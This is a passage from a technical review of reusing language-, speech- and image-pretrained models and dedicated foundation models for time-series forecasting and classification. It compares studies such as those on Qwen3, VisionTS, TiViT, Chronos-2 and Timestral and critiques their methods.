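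Riachi and colleagues tested 72 combinations of settings on the 220-million-weight model with bins, and the language-trained weights did better in most of them. But their main summary compares averages over all combinations, while a developer would care about the best combination for each starting point. The learning rates also covered only a tenfold range, from 0.0001 to 0.001. The choice of model may have favoured transfer too. They picked T5 because an earlier study had found that it transferred well to brain recordings, and because they had seen in early trials that the result depended on the language model.

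### Qwen3 on GIFT-Eval data

Two later studies trained the newer Qwen3-0.6B on the time series collection that accompanies the GIFT-Eval benchmark. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of binning the readings and tuned the training settings separately for each configuration. The table gives the MASE at the end of training, with the language-trained start first and the random start second. "Uneven" bins are narrower near the middle of the range.

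| Rescaling and type of bin | 512 bins | 1,024 bins | 4,096 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by mean size, equal bins | 4.868 / 5.226 | 3.147 / 3.440 | 2.473 / 2.705 |
| Divide by mean size, uneven bins | 2.813 / 2.606 | 2.519 / 2.473 | 2.554 / 2.853 |
| Subtract mean, divide by standard deviation, equal bins | 2.342 / 2.557 | 2.389 / 2.481 | 2.594 / 2.639 |

Starting from language-trained weights gave better results than starting from random weights in seven of the nine settings. Chance alone would produce at least this many wins about 9% of the time. The choice of bins often mattered more than the starting weights. With 512 bins, changing the rescaling halved the language-trained model's error, while changing the starting weights made a difference of about 8% at most.

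The same experiments show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better forecast, even when two models use the same bins. With 1,024 equal bins and values divided by their mean size, the model started from random weights had a slightly lower loss (1.697 against 1.700) but a 9% higher forecast error (MASE). Riachi and colleagues reported only losses, so the gap in forecast accuracy between their models is unknown.

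In their 2026 study, Roger and colleagues used the 1,024 equal bins from the last row of the table and training data from 152 datasets. Each model received 512 readings and learned to predict the next 64. They trained the language model in four ways, from updating every weight to updating only the input and output layers. The transfer factors compare each version with a randomly initialized copy whose weights could all change, because a frozen random network would be a weak baseline. The CRPS figures are from step 128 and compare each version with a random copy trained under the same restrictions.

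| Trainable parts | Transfer factor | CRPS, one step ahead: language / random | CRPS, 64 steps ahead: language / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6.8 | 49.5 / 151.8 | 119.0 / 168.9 |
| LoRA on attention | 5.2 | 20.1 / 154.5 | 137.2 / 171.4 |
| LoRA on attention, plus input and output layers | 3.4 | 22.5 / 50.7 | 138.8 / 137.9 |
| Input and output layers only | 2.3 | 59.6 / 111.6 | 141.5 / 141.3 |

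The head start is large for forecasts one step ahead, but for 64 steps ahead it disappears in the last two rows. At this early point, none of the versions had matched the statistical method ARIMA, which scored 11.9 and 116.6. The factors are rough because they come from a single random seed. Also, adding trainable input and output layers to LoRA lowered the factor from 5.2 to 3.4, even though it gave the model more freedom to adapt.

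By step 4,096, models started from language-trained and random weights had reached similar errors in all four versions. Roger and colleagues state in their appendix that pretraining sped up training "rather than alter the final solution". Step 128 corresponds to 9.4 million readings, as many as in about 160 twelve-lead ECGs at the full sampling rate, and step 4,096 corresponds to 302 million, or about 5,000 ECGs. The ECG dataset PTB-XL has more than four times that many recordings, so a developer with an archive of that size might get no lasting benefit from language-trained weights. The head start could matter for a developer with a few hundred recordings. But the data in these experiments were far more varied than a set of ECGs, so the numbers for ECGs could be quite different.

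Four papers at workshops of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference are best counted together with the longer paper as one piece of evidence. *Language Pretraining Gives Structured Forecasters a Sequential Prior* describes the same model, data, training methods and analyses as the longer paper, so it is almost certainly the same study. The abstracts of *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining*, *Feature Geometry of Language Models Transfer Across Modalities to Time Series* and *Reusable Low-Rank Subspaces Explain Why Cross-Modal Transfer Adapts with Tiny Updates* each match part of that study.

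### The shared-manifold explanation

Roger and colleagues also investigated why text-trained weights give a head start. Each layer of a language model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token in a passage. They propose that pretraining arranges these states on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that paths along this surface resemble time series. Fine-tuning would then mostly connect the readings to this existing structure, and knowledge of what a signal means would matter little.

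#### Turning Wikipedia into time series

They first ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens through the frozen Qwen3 model. For each token $t$, they joined the hidden states of all 28 layers into one vector $h_t$ with 28,672 entries. A linear probe then turned this vector into a single number,

$$\hat{y}_t = w\cdot h_t+b,$$

so that each passage became a series of 512 numbers, which they rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Nothing in the data said which series a passage ought to produce. At each training step, the software drew 128 candidates from a bank of 10,000 real series, picked the one closest to the probe's output, and adjusted $w$ and $b$ to bring the output closer to it. A second term in the loss penalised outputs with similar frequencies, because otherwise the probe could turn every passage into the same curve.

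The outputs matched 686 different real series. On 1,000 held-out passages, the average squared distance to the nearest series was 0.72. For two series with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$, this distance equals $2(1-r)$, so a typical match had a correlation of about 0.64. That is a loose resemblance, given that each output could match any of 10,000 series.

To test whether the pretrained weights were responsible, Roger and colleagues ran a two-by-two control, training the probe on pretrained or random weights and feeding the model either real text or random tokens. Random weights with real text matched only 54 different series, and pretrained weights with random tokens matched only 4. An appendix table reports an average over 200 different matches for random weights with real text, which is inconsistent with the count of 54. However, the table also compares equal numbers of matches,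 and the pretrained model with real text does better in each of those comparisons. Over the best 54 matches, its average distance was 0.350, compared with 0.721 for random weights with real text.

The control is good evidence that the structure comes from language training rather than the transformer's design, but it does not show that fine-tuning uses this structure. The probe could search 28,672 dimensions for one direction that looks like a time series, and the model may rely on quite different directions when it forecasts. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) also challenges a strong version of the idea, reporting in its abstract that separately trained encoders for time series, images and text produce nearly unrelated representations until further training aligns them. The two findings can both be true because a trained probe is itself a form of alignment.

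#### Forecasting with retrieved text

If the curves from text share the dynamics of real series, they should help predict those series. Roger and colleagues tested this on 500 real series of 512 readings each. For each series, they searched 10,000 curves made from Wikipedia passages for the one that best fitted the first 256 readings, then used the rest of that curve as the forecast. The average squared error was 1.91, which is 16% lower than the 2.27 from repeating the last reading.

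However, the retrieved curve beat repeating the last reading on only 37% of the series. Its better average came from a minority of cases with large changes of level, where repeating the last reading fails badly. That baseline is also weak. For pure noise with a variance of 1, repeating the last reading has an expected squared error of 2, while predicting the average has an error of 1. The study also did not compare text with other sources of curves. Smooth random curves might have worked as well, and the earlier part of the same series is an obvious source to test, given how well simple copying forecasts. I would treat this result only as a hint that the curves contain something useful.

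#### Agreement between gradients

The next piece of evidence concerns the training itself. For any example, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter the loss fastest. If different examples call for changes in unrelated directions, most of their effect cancels out when the software averages them. For $n$ gradients of length 1 with an average cosine similarity of $c$, the average gradient has length

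$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}.$$

With 32 examples, this is 0.18 if $c=0$ and 0.72 if $c=0.5$.

Roger and colleagues measured this gradient similarity on 32 series. In the language-trained model, it was high from the first step, and the error began to fall at once. In the random model, it stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the error began to fall only then. This describes the head start well but may not explain it. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients could agree simply because pretrained weights have a more suitable size and spread. Lu and colleagues controlled for this in their image experiments by using random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones, and that control would be worth repeating here. The unadapted language model might also make much the same mistake on every series, so that every example initially needs the same correction.

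#### Small changes to the weights

LoRA can change each weight matrix in only a few directions, four or eight in this study. With LoRA on the attention layers alone, the model kept most of the speed-up from full fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues take this as a sign that the useful structure was already there and needed only a small adjustment.

The randomly initialized copies weaken this argument, because small updates can be enough even when there is no pretrained structure to reuse. At step 128, the random model with LoRA and trainable input and output layers had a one-step CRPS of 50.7, about the same as the fully fine-tuned language model. By step 4,096, random models with mostly frozen layers also had errors similar to those of their language-trained counterparts.

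The researchers also tracked the effective rank of the hidden states, which measures how many directions they vary in. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation in direction $i$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right).$$

Effective rank equals 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 10 if it spreads evenly over ten directions. For time series, the average effective rank of the random model's layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. The language-trained model's average fell from about 50 to 27, although the effective rank of its middle layers rose. The random model thus had to concentrate its variation in far fewer directions before it was useful for forecasting, while the language-trained model started closer to that state.

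Even so, the two models arranged inputs similarly in a middle layer. On artificial waves and trends, their similarity scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.988, where 1 means the same arrangement apart from rotation and scale. The model that started from random weights represented a sine wave more simply, with 72–73% of the variation in two dimensions, compared with 25–41% in the language-trained model. The similar arrangements may help explain why the two models reached similar errors.

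#### Features that text and series share

Finally, Roger and colleagues looked for features that respond to both text and time series. For each layer, they trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models using the same 4,096 features, only 64 of which could be active at once. One feature responds to series that jump from a low level to a high one, and to text full of measurements and unit conversions. Another responds to isolated spikes and to accounts of naval battles with exact times. A third responds to missing readings and to text with missing words.

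These examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked them because the links were clear, and connecting a spike with a naval battle still depends partly on interpretation. We don't know how often a randomly chosen feature would show a similar link.

They also removed individual attention heads and feed-forward networks from a fine-tuned model to see which ones mattered for periodic series. One head and the feed-forward network in layer 1 mattered most. Removing both raised the loss by 15.5, which is 1.5 times the sum of their separate effects. When the five components that mattered most for periodic series were removed from the original language model, its predictions worsened most on passages with lists and repeated sentence patterns. This fits the idea that text and series share a mechanism for repetition. But the removal also raised the average loss on text by 4.53, which means that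 the typical probability of the correct token fell about 93-fold. Such heavy damage suggests that the model uses these components for more than repetition. Roger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

The explanation is based on one small model, one collection of training data and one way of binning. We don't know whether it holds for a language model a hundred times larger.

### Can the random start catch up?

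Random weights caught up with T5 in Ansari and colleagues' experiments and with Qwen3 in the 2026 study, so the claim that they "can't catch up" is hard to maintain as a general rule. Alexis Roger and Irina Rish co-wrote both the 2025 paper that makes the claim and the 2026 study, so the later result does not come from a rival group.

The findings are easier to reconcile if the title refers only to the training runs that Riachi and colleagues carried out. Their random models stopped improving under the settings they used, but this does not prove that the models had reached their limit, because a different learning rate or a longer run might have led to further improvement. In the 2026 experiments, the random model made almost no progress at first and then improved quickly. This is only a partial parallel, because Riachi and colleagues saw their plateau later in training. The two studies also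 differ in model, data and measure of error, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which is responsible for the different findings.

Starting from language-trained weights may still give a small permanent advantage. In the 2025 experiments with Qwen3, under the setting that the 2026 study later adopted, the language-trained start ended with a MASE 3.7% lower than the random start. A single run isn't enough to tell whether the two are level or the language-trained start is slightly ahead.

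Even pretraining on time series sometimes adds little. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, froze seven pretrained time-series models and trained simple classifiers on their outputs, then did the same with five randomly initialized copies of each. Across 183 comparisons on series with several channels, the average accuracy was 68.9% with pretrained weights and 66.4% with random ones. These results are for classification with frozen layers and don't carry over directly to forecasting, but they make it less surprising that weights trained on text give no large lasting advantage.

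This result only partly supports the argument against text pretraining. The sixfold reduction in training steps is evidence against the strong claim that nothing useful transfers, especially as the weights are free to download. The fading advantage is consistent with the weak claim, but none of these studies tested whether the same amount of computation would achieve more if used to train on signals.

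### The cost to the model's language ability

Full fine-tuning on time series destroyed much of what Qwen3 had learned about text. Roger and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia passages, fine-tuning reduced the effective rank of the model's hidden states from about 165 to about 25 and made it much worse at predicting the next word. This loss doesn't matter if the model is only used for forecasting, but it does if the model is supposed to read an ECG and then discuss it with a doctor.

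LoRA offers a partial solution because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so software can switch the added weights on for a forecast and off for a conversation. Switching does not help when a user asks a question about a recording, because the model has to process words and readings together. Roger and colleagues did not measure how well the model handled text with the added weights switched on.

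Their bins reuse vocabulary entries that belong to pieces of words, so a combined model could distinguish readings from words in a mixed input only by context. It would need separate entries for the bins, which is one reason *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* recommends using few bins. It would probably also need ordinary text in its training data, which Lin and colleagues included when they trained Qwen3 models on series written as digits.

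## Models trained on speech or images as a starting point

Starting a forecaster from text-trained weights can help, but weights trained on other data might help as much or more. Researchers have tried weights trained on speech recordings and on photographs, and both have produced good results on measurement data.

### Speech as a measurement stream

A speech recording is a measurement stream. A microphone measures changes in air pressure thousands of times a second, producing a time series with one channel. Narain, Aldeneh and Ren (2025) point out in *Speech Foundation Models Generalize to Time Series Tasks from Wearable Sensor Data* that speech and wearable-sensor data both contain power in particular frequency bands, repeating cycles, and short characteristic shapes such as spikes.

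Speech is also plentiful. The large version of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model, was trained on 60,000 hours of recordings, according to *Speech foundation models on intelligibility prediction for hearing-impaired listeners* (2024). At 16,000 readings a second, that is about 3.5 trillion, more than 400 times as many as Qiu and colleagues collected for their large forecasting test.

HuBERT, a related model, has the same two main parts as wav2vec 2.0. First, convolutional layers slide small learned filters along the waveform and turn each stretch into a vector. A transformer then relates these vectors to each other. In wav2vec 2.0, each vector covers 25 milliseconds and starts 20 milliseconds after the previous one (*Seq2seq for Automatic Paraphasia Detection in Aphasic Speech* (2023)). These intervals correspond to 400 and 320 readings, respectively.

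Both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are pretrained by hiding parts of the recording from the transformer. According to *Transferring speech-generic and depression-specific knowledge for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023), wav2vec 2.0 picks out the correct hidden sound from several candidates, while HuBERT predicts which of a set of precomputed clusters the hidden sound belongs to. Neither task requires a transcript.

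Voice2Series, an early attempt to reuse speech models, started from a network that recognises spoken commands. As Narain and colleagues describe it, the method retrained some layers for each new task and then matched the network's old labels to the new classes, so that "yes" and "left", for example, might both mean a normal heartbeat. *Model Reprogramming* (2022) reports that Voice2Series equalled or beat the best earlier result on 19 of 30 single-channel datasets, though the retraining may account for some of that. *Investigation of Self-supervised Pre-trained Models for Classification of Voice Quality from Speech* (2023) applied wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to readings from an accelerometer on the neck, but the vibrations this sensor measures come from the voice itself.

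### HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on wearable data

Narain and colleagues at Apple kept both speech models frozen and fed them sensor readings in place of audio. They trained only a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's vectors as input. The tasks were to detect arrhythmia from ten seconds of ECG, to recognise activities such as walking from accelerometer readings, and to classify one minute of readings from an optical pulse sensor as baseline, stress, amusement or meditation.

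The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show F1 averaged over the activities. The speech columns use a small neural network as the probe. The last column shows results for a neural network trained from scratch in the first two rows, and for a random forest with hand-made features in the others.

| Task | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | Best model pretrained on the same type of sensor | No pretraining |
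|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia, ECG | 94.0 | 96.1 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
| Mood, pulse sensor | 77.5 | 70.8 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Activity, wrist (HHAR), 2 seconds | 69.0 | 74.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Activity, waist (Motionsense), 2 seconds | 93.1 | 93.4 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| Activity, leg (PAMAP2), 2 seconds | 60.5 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 67.0 |
| Activity, wrist (PAMAP2), 10 seconds | 73.6 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 66.6 |
| Activity, wrist (Opportunity), 10 seconds | 50.3 | 50.8 | 69.1 | 33.4 |

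The speech models lead in the first four rows. On the leg data, hand-made features did best. On the two ten-second activity tasks, the speech models scored 12 and 18 points below RelCon, a model pretrained on accelerometer data. Their lead on ECGs is smaller in AUROC, at 0.97 against 0.92 for the best ECG-trained model. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the classifier's threshold, so the choice of threshold may explain part of the 15-point gap in accuracy.

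The sensors took 64 to 250 readings a second, but HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 process any input as if it had 16,000. To these models, an ECG with 250 readings a second is therefore like a recording played 64 times too fast. A pulse of 72 beats a minute, or 1.2 Hz, becomes a hum of 77 Hz, about the pitch of a very deep voice. The main frequencies of an ECG, up to 35 Hz, end up below about 2,200 Hz, well within the range of speech. This accidental match may help the transfer, in which case the results would depend on the sampling rate.

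Probes worked better on the transformer's early layers than on its late ones, especially with wav2vec 2.0. Narain and colleagues take this as a sign that the convolutional layers before the transformer are particularly useful. Some of HuBERT's first filters let through only certain frequencies, and others are shaped like spikes or repeating waves.

The short inputs support the same conclusion. A two-second accelerometer window has 200 readings per axis, which the researchers stretched to 400, just enough for one vector. With a single vector, attention has nothing to combine, so only the convolutions can use the order of the readings. Even a ten-second ECG produces only seven vectors.

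However, convolutional filters can be useful without being trained on speech. The time-series classifier ROCKET uses filters with random weights. In tests by Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, it averaged 75.4% on 24 datasets with several channels, while the best of seven pretrained time-series models averaged 73.1%. Narain and colleagues did not test HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0 with random weights, so it is unclear how much of their result depends on the models' speech training.

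### Forecasting by completing an image

During pretraining, a masked autoencoder for images receives only a quarter of the squares in each photograph and reconstructs the rest. *VisionTS* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) turned forecasting into the same task, using a model pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

VisionTS cuts the past readings into stretches one cycle long and places them side by side as the columns of a grey image, with higher readings shown brighter. For hourly electricity load, each column is a day and each row is an hour of the day. A daily cycle then appears as horizontal bands, and a rising trend makes the image brighter from left to right. VisionTS squeezes this image into the left part of the frame and hides the right part, which the model fills in. VisionTS then reads the forecast from the pixels just past the boundary and converts it back to the original units.

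If the frame is $N$ squares wide, the past readings take up

$$n=\left\lfloor c\,N\,\frac{L}{L+H}\right\rfloor$$

of them, where $L$ is the number of past readings, $H$ is the horizon and $c$ is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.4. The frame is 14 squares wide and each square is 16 pixels wide. With 120 days of hourly readings and a four-day forecast, $n$ is 5, so the 120 days share 80 columns of pixels. Each column covers a day and a half, and the whole forecast comes from fewer than three columns. The method can therefore continue a daily pattern or a slow trend, but it has little room for differences between one day and the next.

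Without any training on time series, VisionTS had an average squared error of 0.309 on six datasets. The best version of Moirai, a time-series foundation model, scored 0.310. The language-based forecasters Time-LLM (built on LLaMA) and OneFitsAll (built on GPT-2) scored 0.336 and 0.360 after training on 10% of each dataset. VisionTS had a lower average error than these two because of its results on the four datasets from electrical transformers. On the other two datasets, electricity use and weather, both language-based forecasters had lower errors.

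On the transformer datasets, VisionTS also beat repeating the last cycle, with an error of 0.344 against 0.482. But it depends on being given the cycle length. When Chen and colleagues set that length to one reading, the error rose to 0.559, worse than repeating the last cycle. They used validation data to choose the cycle length and the amount of past data for each dataset, so "zero-shot" here means only that the model's weights stayed the same.

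Chen and colleagues also repeated the removal tests that Tan and colleagues had applied to language-based forecasters. This time they fine-tuned VisionTS's layer normalisation, usually for a single pass through the data. The average error on the transformer datasets was 0.333 with the image model, 0.384 with one attention layer in its place and 0.565 with no replacement. Removing the image model made the forecasts worse, unlike removing GPT-2 from OneFitsAll. But if the replacement layer was also trained for only one pass, the test favoured the pretrained model, because new layers need more training.

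The control with random weights scored 0.417, but that figure is unreliable. The control's eight scores match, to three decimal places, those from another experiment in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of the pretrained model. Such exact agreement is very unlikely, so at least one set of scores is probably a copying error.

Larger models and pretraining did not always improve forecasts. Image models with 330 and 657 million weights forecast slightly worse than the one with 112 million. On the influenza data, the smallest dataset, the fine-tuned VisionTS had a squared error of 1.899, compared with 1.443 for PatchTST, a transformer trained from scratch.

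When it came out, VisionTS ranked first by MASE among the seven foundation models that Chen and colleagues compared on GIFT-Eval. They acknowledge that newer models have since passed it, though they suspect that some of these had seen the test data. Two of the models it beat in their tests, Moirai and TimesFM, have since been replaced by stronger versions, including Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-3. VisionTS also forecasts each channel separately and gives no measure of uncertainty.

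### Classifying series with image models

*Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) uses image models to label series instead of forecasting them. Its method, TiViT, also stacks pieces of a series into a grey image, but it doesn't need to know the cycle length. For a series of $T$ readings, each piece has $\sqrt{T}$ readings and overlaps the previous one by 90%. An ECG of 2,500 readings, for example, gives pieces of 50 readings, each starting five readings after the start of the one before. A frozen vision transformer processes the image, and a linear classifier, the only part that is trained, labels the series using the vectors from one of the transformer's layers. Unlike a vision-language model answering questions about a plot, TiViT produces no words.

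TiViT averaged 81.6% on the 128 single-channel datasets of the UCR archive, compared with 80.1% for Mantis and 79.0% for Moment, both pretrained on time series. It scored 72.0% on 27 multichannel datasets from the UEA archive, where Mantis scored 72.4%. TiViT's lead over Mantis was larger on the ten UCR datasets with the fewest training examples (16 to 20 each), at 90.5% to 87.2%. Combining the two models' vectors raised the UCR average to 83.1%, so the vectors contained partly different information.

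The most useful layers were 40% to 70% of the way through the image models. The speech models' late layers were also less useful than earlier ones, which suggests that general pattern detection transfers rather than knowledge of particular words or objects.

TiViT's image model, OpenCLIP, learned partly from language, by matching two billion images with their captions. However, the captions seem to make little difference. Among image models of the same size, DINOv3, which learned from images alone, scored 80.2% on the UCR archive, compared with 80.8% for OpenCLIP and 79.1% for SigLIP 2, which also used captions. Masked autoencoders, the type of model in VisionTS, did worse at 73.8% to 76.7%, but they had learned from only about 1.5 million images.

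Roschmann and colleagues suggested that features learned from the small public collections of time series could not match those learned from billions of images. Newer time-series models have overtaken that conclusion. Feofanov, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification*, tested old and new models under one procedure, with the same type of linear classifier on top of each:

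| Model | Pretraining data | Weights | UCR | UEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MantisV2 | Time series | 2.2 million | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| TiConvNext (TiViT's method with a convolutional network) | Captioned images | 180 million | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| TS2Vec-FM | Artificial time series | 1.6 million | 83.3% | 75.3% |
| TiViT | Captioned images | 277 million | 82.9% | 73.3% |
| TS2Vec, trained separately on each dataset | None | 0.6 million | 81.4% | 70.8% |
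| Moment | Time series | 161 million | 79.8% | 71.7% |

The image models are still close on single-channel data, but they are about two points behind on multichannel data and have roughly a hundred times as many weights. The UEA scores are the fairer test of TS2Vec-FM, because Feofanov and colleagues used UCR accuracy to choose which version to keep.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare language-trained, speech-trained, image-trained and random weights on measurement data under one protocol. Lu and colleagues came close by testing a frozen image-trained transformer alongside GPT-2 and random weights, but they did not include a speech model or sensor data.

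Scores from separate studies can't fill this gap, because small differences in set-up affect them. TiViT scored 81.6% on the UCR archive in its own study and 82.9% in the one by Feofanov and colleagues. That 1.3-point difference is almost as large as TiViT's original lead over Mantis.

The ranking can also reverse from one task to another. On 91 UCR datasets, Roschmann and colleagues list the image-trained TiViT at 83.4% and OneFitsAll, which uses a text-trained GPT-2, at 56.6%. The training procedure may explain OneFitsAll's low score, which they took from an earlier paper where TimesNet, a network with no pretraining, did about as badly at 57.2%. In their forecasting comparison, OneFitsAll was ahead, with a squared error of 1.979 on influenza cases over 60 weeks, compared with 3.023 for TiViT.

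The studies also prepare the readings differently. VisionTS receives the length of the cycle, HuBERT receives a waveform at the wrong speed, and OneFitsAll receives patches through a newly trained layer. Any of these choices could affect the results more than the pretraining data does.

A fair experiment would start transformers of the same size from each type of weights and train them on the same recordings. It would use the same safeguards as a good comparison of language-trained and random weights, and vary the training set from a few dozen recordings to many thousands.

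The input layers are harder to control for. If each model keeps its own, the experiment tests those layers and the transformer together. Giving all the models the same new input layer removes the speech models' convolutional filters, which may be their most useful part. Researchers would need to run both versions. If speech-trained weights did better only when each model kept its own input layers, the filters would be the likely reason.

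## Models pretrained on time series alone

Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of time series and no text. One of them, TimesFM-3, forecast better than the language models that read the same series as digits. Google released it in August 2026, and several groups have since published models with better scores.

### From readings to quantiles

The software first rescales the series. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and, in many recent models, applies the inverse hyperbolic sine:

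$$\tilde{x}=\operatorname{arcsinh}\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \operatorname{arcsinh}(z)=\log\left(z+\sqrt{z^2+1}\right).$$

This function barely changes small values but compresses large ones. A reading 2 standard deviations above the mean becomes 1.44, and one 20 standard deviations above becomes 3.69. Two large spikes of different heights therefore remain different, whereas binning could put both in the top bin.

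Next, the software cuts the series into patches. The small network that turns a patch of 32 readings into a vector often receives 64 numbers, the 32 readings and 32 flags that mark which readings are missing. Without the flags, a gap filled with zeros would look like real readings of zero.

The vectors then pass through a transformer. In an encoder-only model, such as Chronos-2, every patch can attend to every other patch. In a decoder-only model, such as the original TimesFM, a patch can attend only to itself and earlier patches, so one pass over a training series produces a forecast after each patch.

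The output layer predicts several quantiles for each future reading. In some models it predicts the median $m$ directly and builds the higher quantiles by adding positive amounts,

$$\hat{y}^{(k)}=m+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log(1+e^{a_j}),$$

where the $a_j$ are outputs of the network. Subtracting similar amounts gives the lower quantiles. This guarantees that the 90% quantile never falls below the 80% quantile. Training minimises the average quantile loss, and the software reverses the rescaling at the end.

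*Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (Yehya, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) compares an encoder-only and a decoder-only model trained on the same data with various patch sizes. Given 2,048 past readings, the encoder-only model forecast best on GIFT-Eval with patches of 8 readings, the smallest size tested at that length. The decoder-only model did best with patches of 64, or 128 for longer forecasts. It predicts one patch at a time, so larger patches mean fewer steps in which errors can build up. The best encoder-only model was more accurate but took about eight times as much computation to train.

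### Chronos, a language model without the language

*Chronos* (2024) examined how much a language model must change to forecast time series. It kept T5's architecture and changed only the vocabulary, to numerical bins plus two special tokens, one for padding and missing readings and one for the end of a series. Before binning, it divided each series by its mean absolute value, which preserves zeros such as a solar panel's output at night. The model received no dates or sampling rate.

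Chronos generates a forecast one token at a time, as a language model generates text, and repeated runs give a range of possible forecasts. The released models use T5's architecture, loss and generation method, but Amazon trained them from random weights, so they contain nothing that T5 learned from text.

Public time series were scarce compared with text, so Chronos's developers made more. They averaged series from different datasets and drew artificial ones from Gaussian processes, which generate random curves whose smoothness, trend and period depend on a chosen formula. On datasets it was not trained on, Chronos forecast about as well as models trained separately on each dataset, and occasionally better.

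### Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0

Later developers dropped much of what Chronos had taken from language models. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder-only model that takes patches as input instead of bins and outputs quantiles instead of token probabilities. The model has 120 million weights and predicts up to 1,024 future readings in one pass.

The main addition is group attention, which relates patches from different channels at the same point in time, after ordinary attention has related the patches within each channel. The channels can include covariates, extra series that may help with the forecast, such as a schedule of public holidays. Group attention raised the model's skill score by 4.1 percentage points on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, 68 of which involve several related series. The skill score is the average percentage by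 which a model's error is lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast.

Few public collections of series have known relationships between channels, so the developers created these relationships artificially. They linked separate artificial series either at the same instant, as when several sensors on a machine respond to a change in load, or with a delay. An earlier report, *Chronos-2* (2025), states that all the model's abilities beyond forecasting single series come from synthetic data. A version trained on synthetic data alone did only slightly worse than the full model.

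The original TimesFM, from 2024, read patches of 32 readings and predicted patches of 128, so it needed fewer steps for a long forecast. TimesFM-3 has 331 million weights and also handles several channels. It learns to predict many patches at once through contiguous patch masking, which hides a run of consecutive patches during training and has the model predict their readings. When forecasting, the model predicts future readings in the same way, as a hidden run of patches.

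*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique in five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion weights. Khwaja and colleagues work at Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems. Datadog's own server metrics, such as processor use and error rates, made up 42.5% of the pretraining data, and artificial series made up the rest. The base models learned from no public time series, yet they forecast well on public benchmarks that cover many other fields. The benchmarks still had some influence, because Khwaja and colleagues used results on GIFT-Eval's validation data to choose the training settings and the mix of data.

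### Timestral

The French company Mistral AI released Timestral, a family of four models with 5, 28, 123 and 209 million weights, on 15 October 2026. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) describe the models in *Timestral*. They pretrained all four only on artificial series, in stretches of 8,192 readings. The series had varied trends, cycles and noise, sudden changes of level and isolated events. In a much shorter second stage, they used a mixture of real and artificial series, in stretches of up to 32,768 readings.

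Timestral's main technical change fixes a drawback of contiguous patch masking. Suppose a training series has patches numbered 0 to 5, and the model should practise predicting patch 3 from patches 0 and 1. Contiguous masking has to hide patch 2, which then stays hidden when the model predicts patches 4 and 5. Training the model more on long forecasts therefore leaves it less history for predicting later patches.

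Timestral gives each patch two tokens. A context token holds the readings, and a prediction token holds only the patch's position. When a forecast starts at patch 2, the prediction token for patch 3 can attend to the context tokens for patches 0 and 1 and to the prediction token for patch 2, but not to the context token for patch 2. Forecasts that start later can use that context token. Context tokens never attend to prediction tokens, so the model processes the history once and reuses it for every forecast. Using two tokens per patch roughly doubles the number of tokens during training, and a gap in the data no longer looks the same as a future patch.

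Covariates with known future values, such as planned holidays, need another safeguard. The model can use all their values, including future ones. If covariates could also attend to the series being forecast, they could pass its future readings back to earlier time steps, where the model is supposed to predict them. Timestral therefore lets the forecast series attend to covariates but not the reverse.

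### Why artificial series can teach forecasting

Petralia and colleagues explain their use of synthetic data in terms of Bayesian inference. The program that generates the training series makes some processes common and others rare, which amounts to a prior $p(f)$ over processes $f$. After some past readings, the ideal forecast averages over all processes that could have produced them:

$$p(y_{\text{future}}\mid y_{\text{past}})=\int p(y_{\text{future}}\mid y_{\text{past}},f)\,p(f\mid y_{\text{past}})\,df.$$

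Suppose a generator produces series that all start 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Three-quarters of them then continue to 6, and the rest stay at 5. The ideal forecast gives 6 a probability of 75% and 5 a probability of 25%, so its 10% quantile is 5 and its median is 6. A network that minimises the quantile loss on many such series will learn these quantiles, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

This explains why the network can forecast for a pump or patient it wasn't trained on, as long as its prior includes something similar. If the generator makes series too noisy, the forecasts will be too wide even for regular series, and if it makes them too regular, the model will be overconfident. Training on real series in the second stage can correct the prior.

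Trained models only roughly approximate this ideal. In *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) created artificial series that followed one of two opposite rules. The last 96 readings were the same under both rules, so only the earlier readings showed which one applied. On the simplest type of series, TimesFM 2.5 had an error of 0.263 when given the last 96 readings and 0.177 when given 512. A program given everything except which of the two rules applied had an error below 0.001 in the one case reported. TimesFM had a harder task because it also had to infer the kind of process, but it clearly left much of the available information unused.

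### Scores

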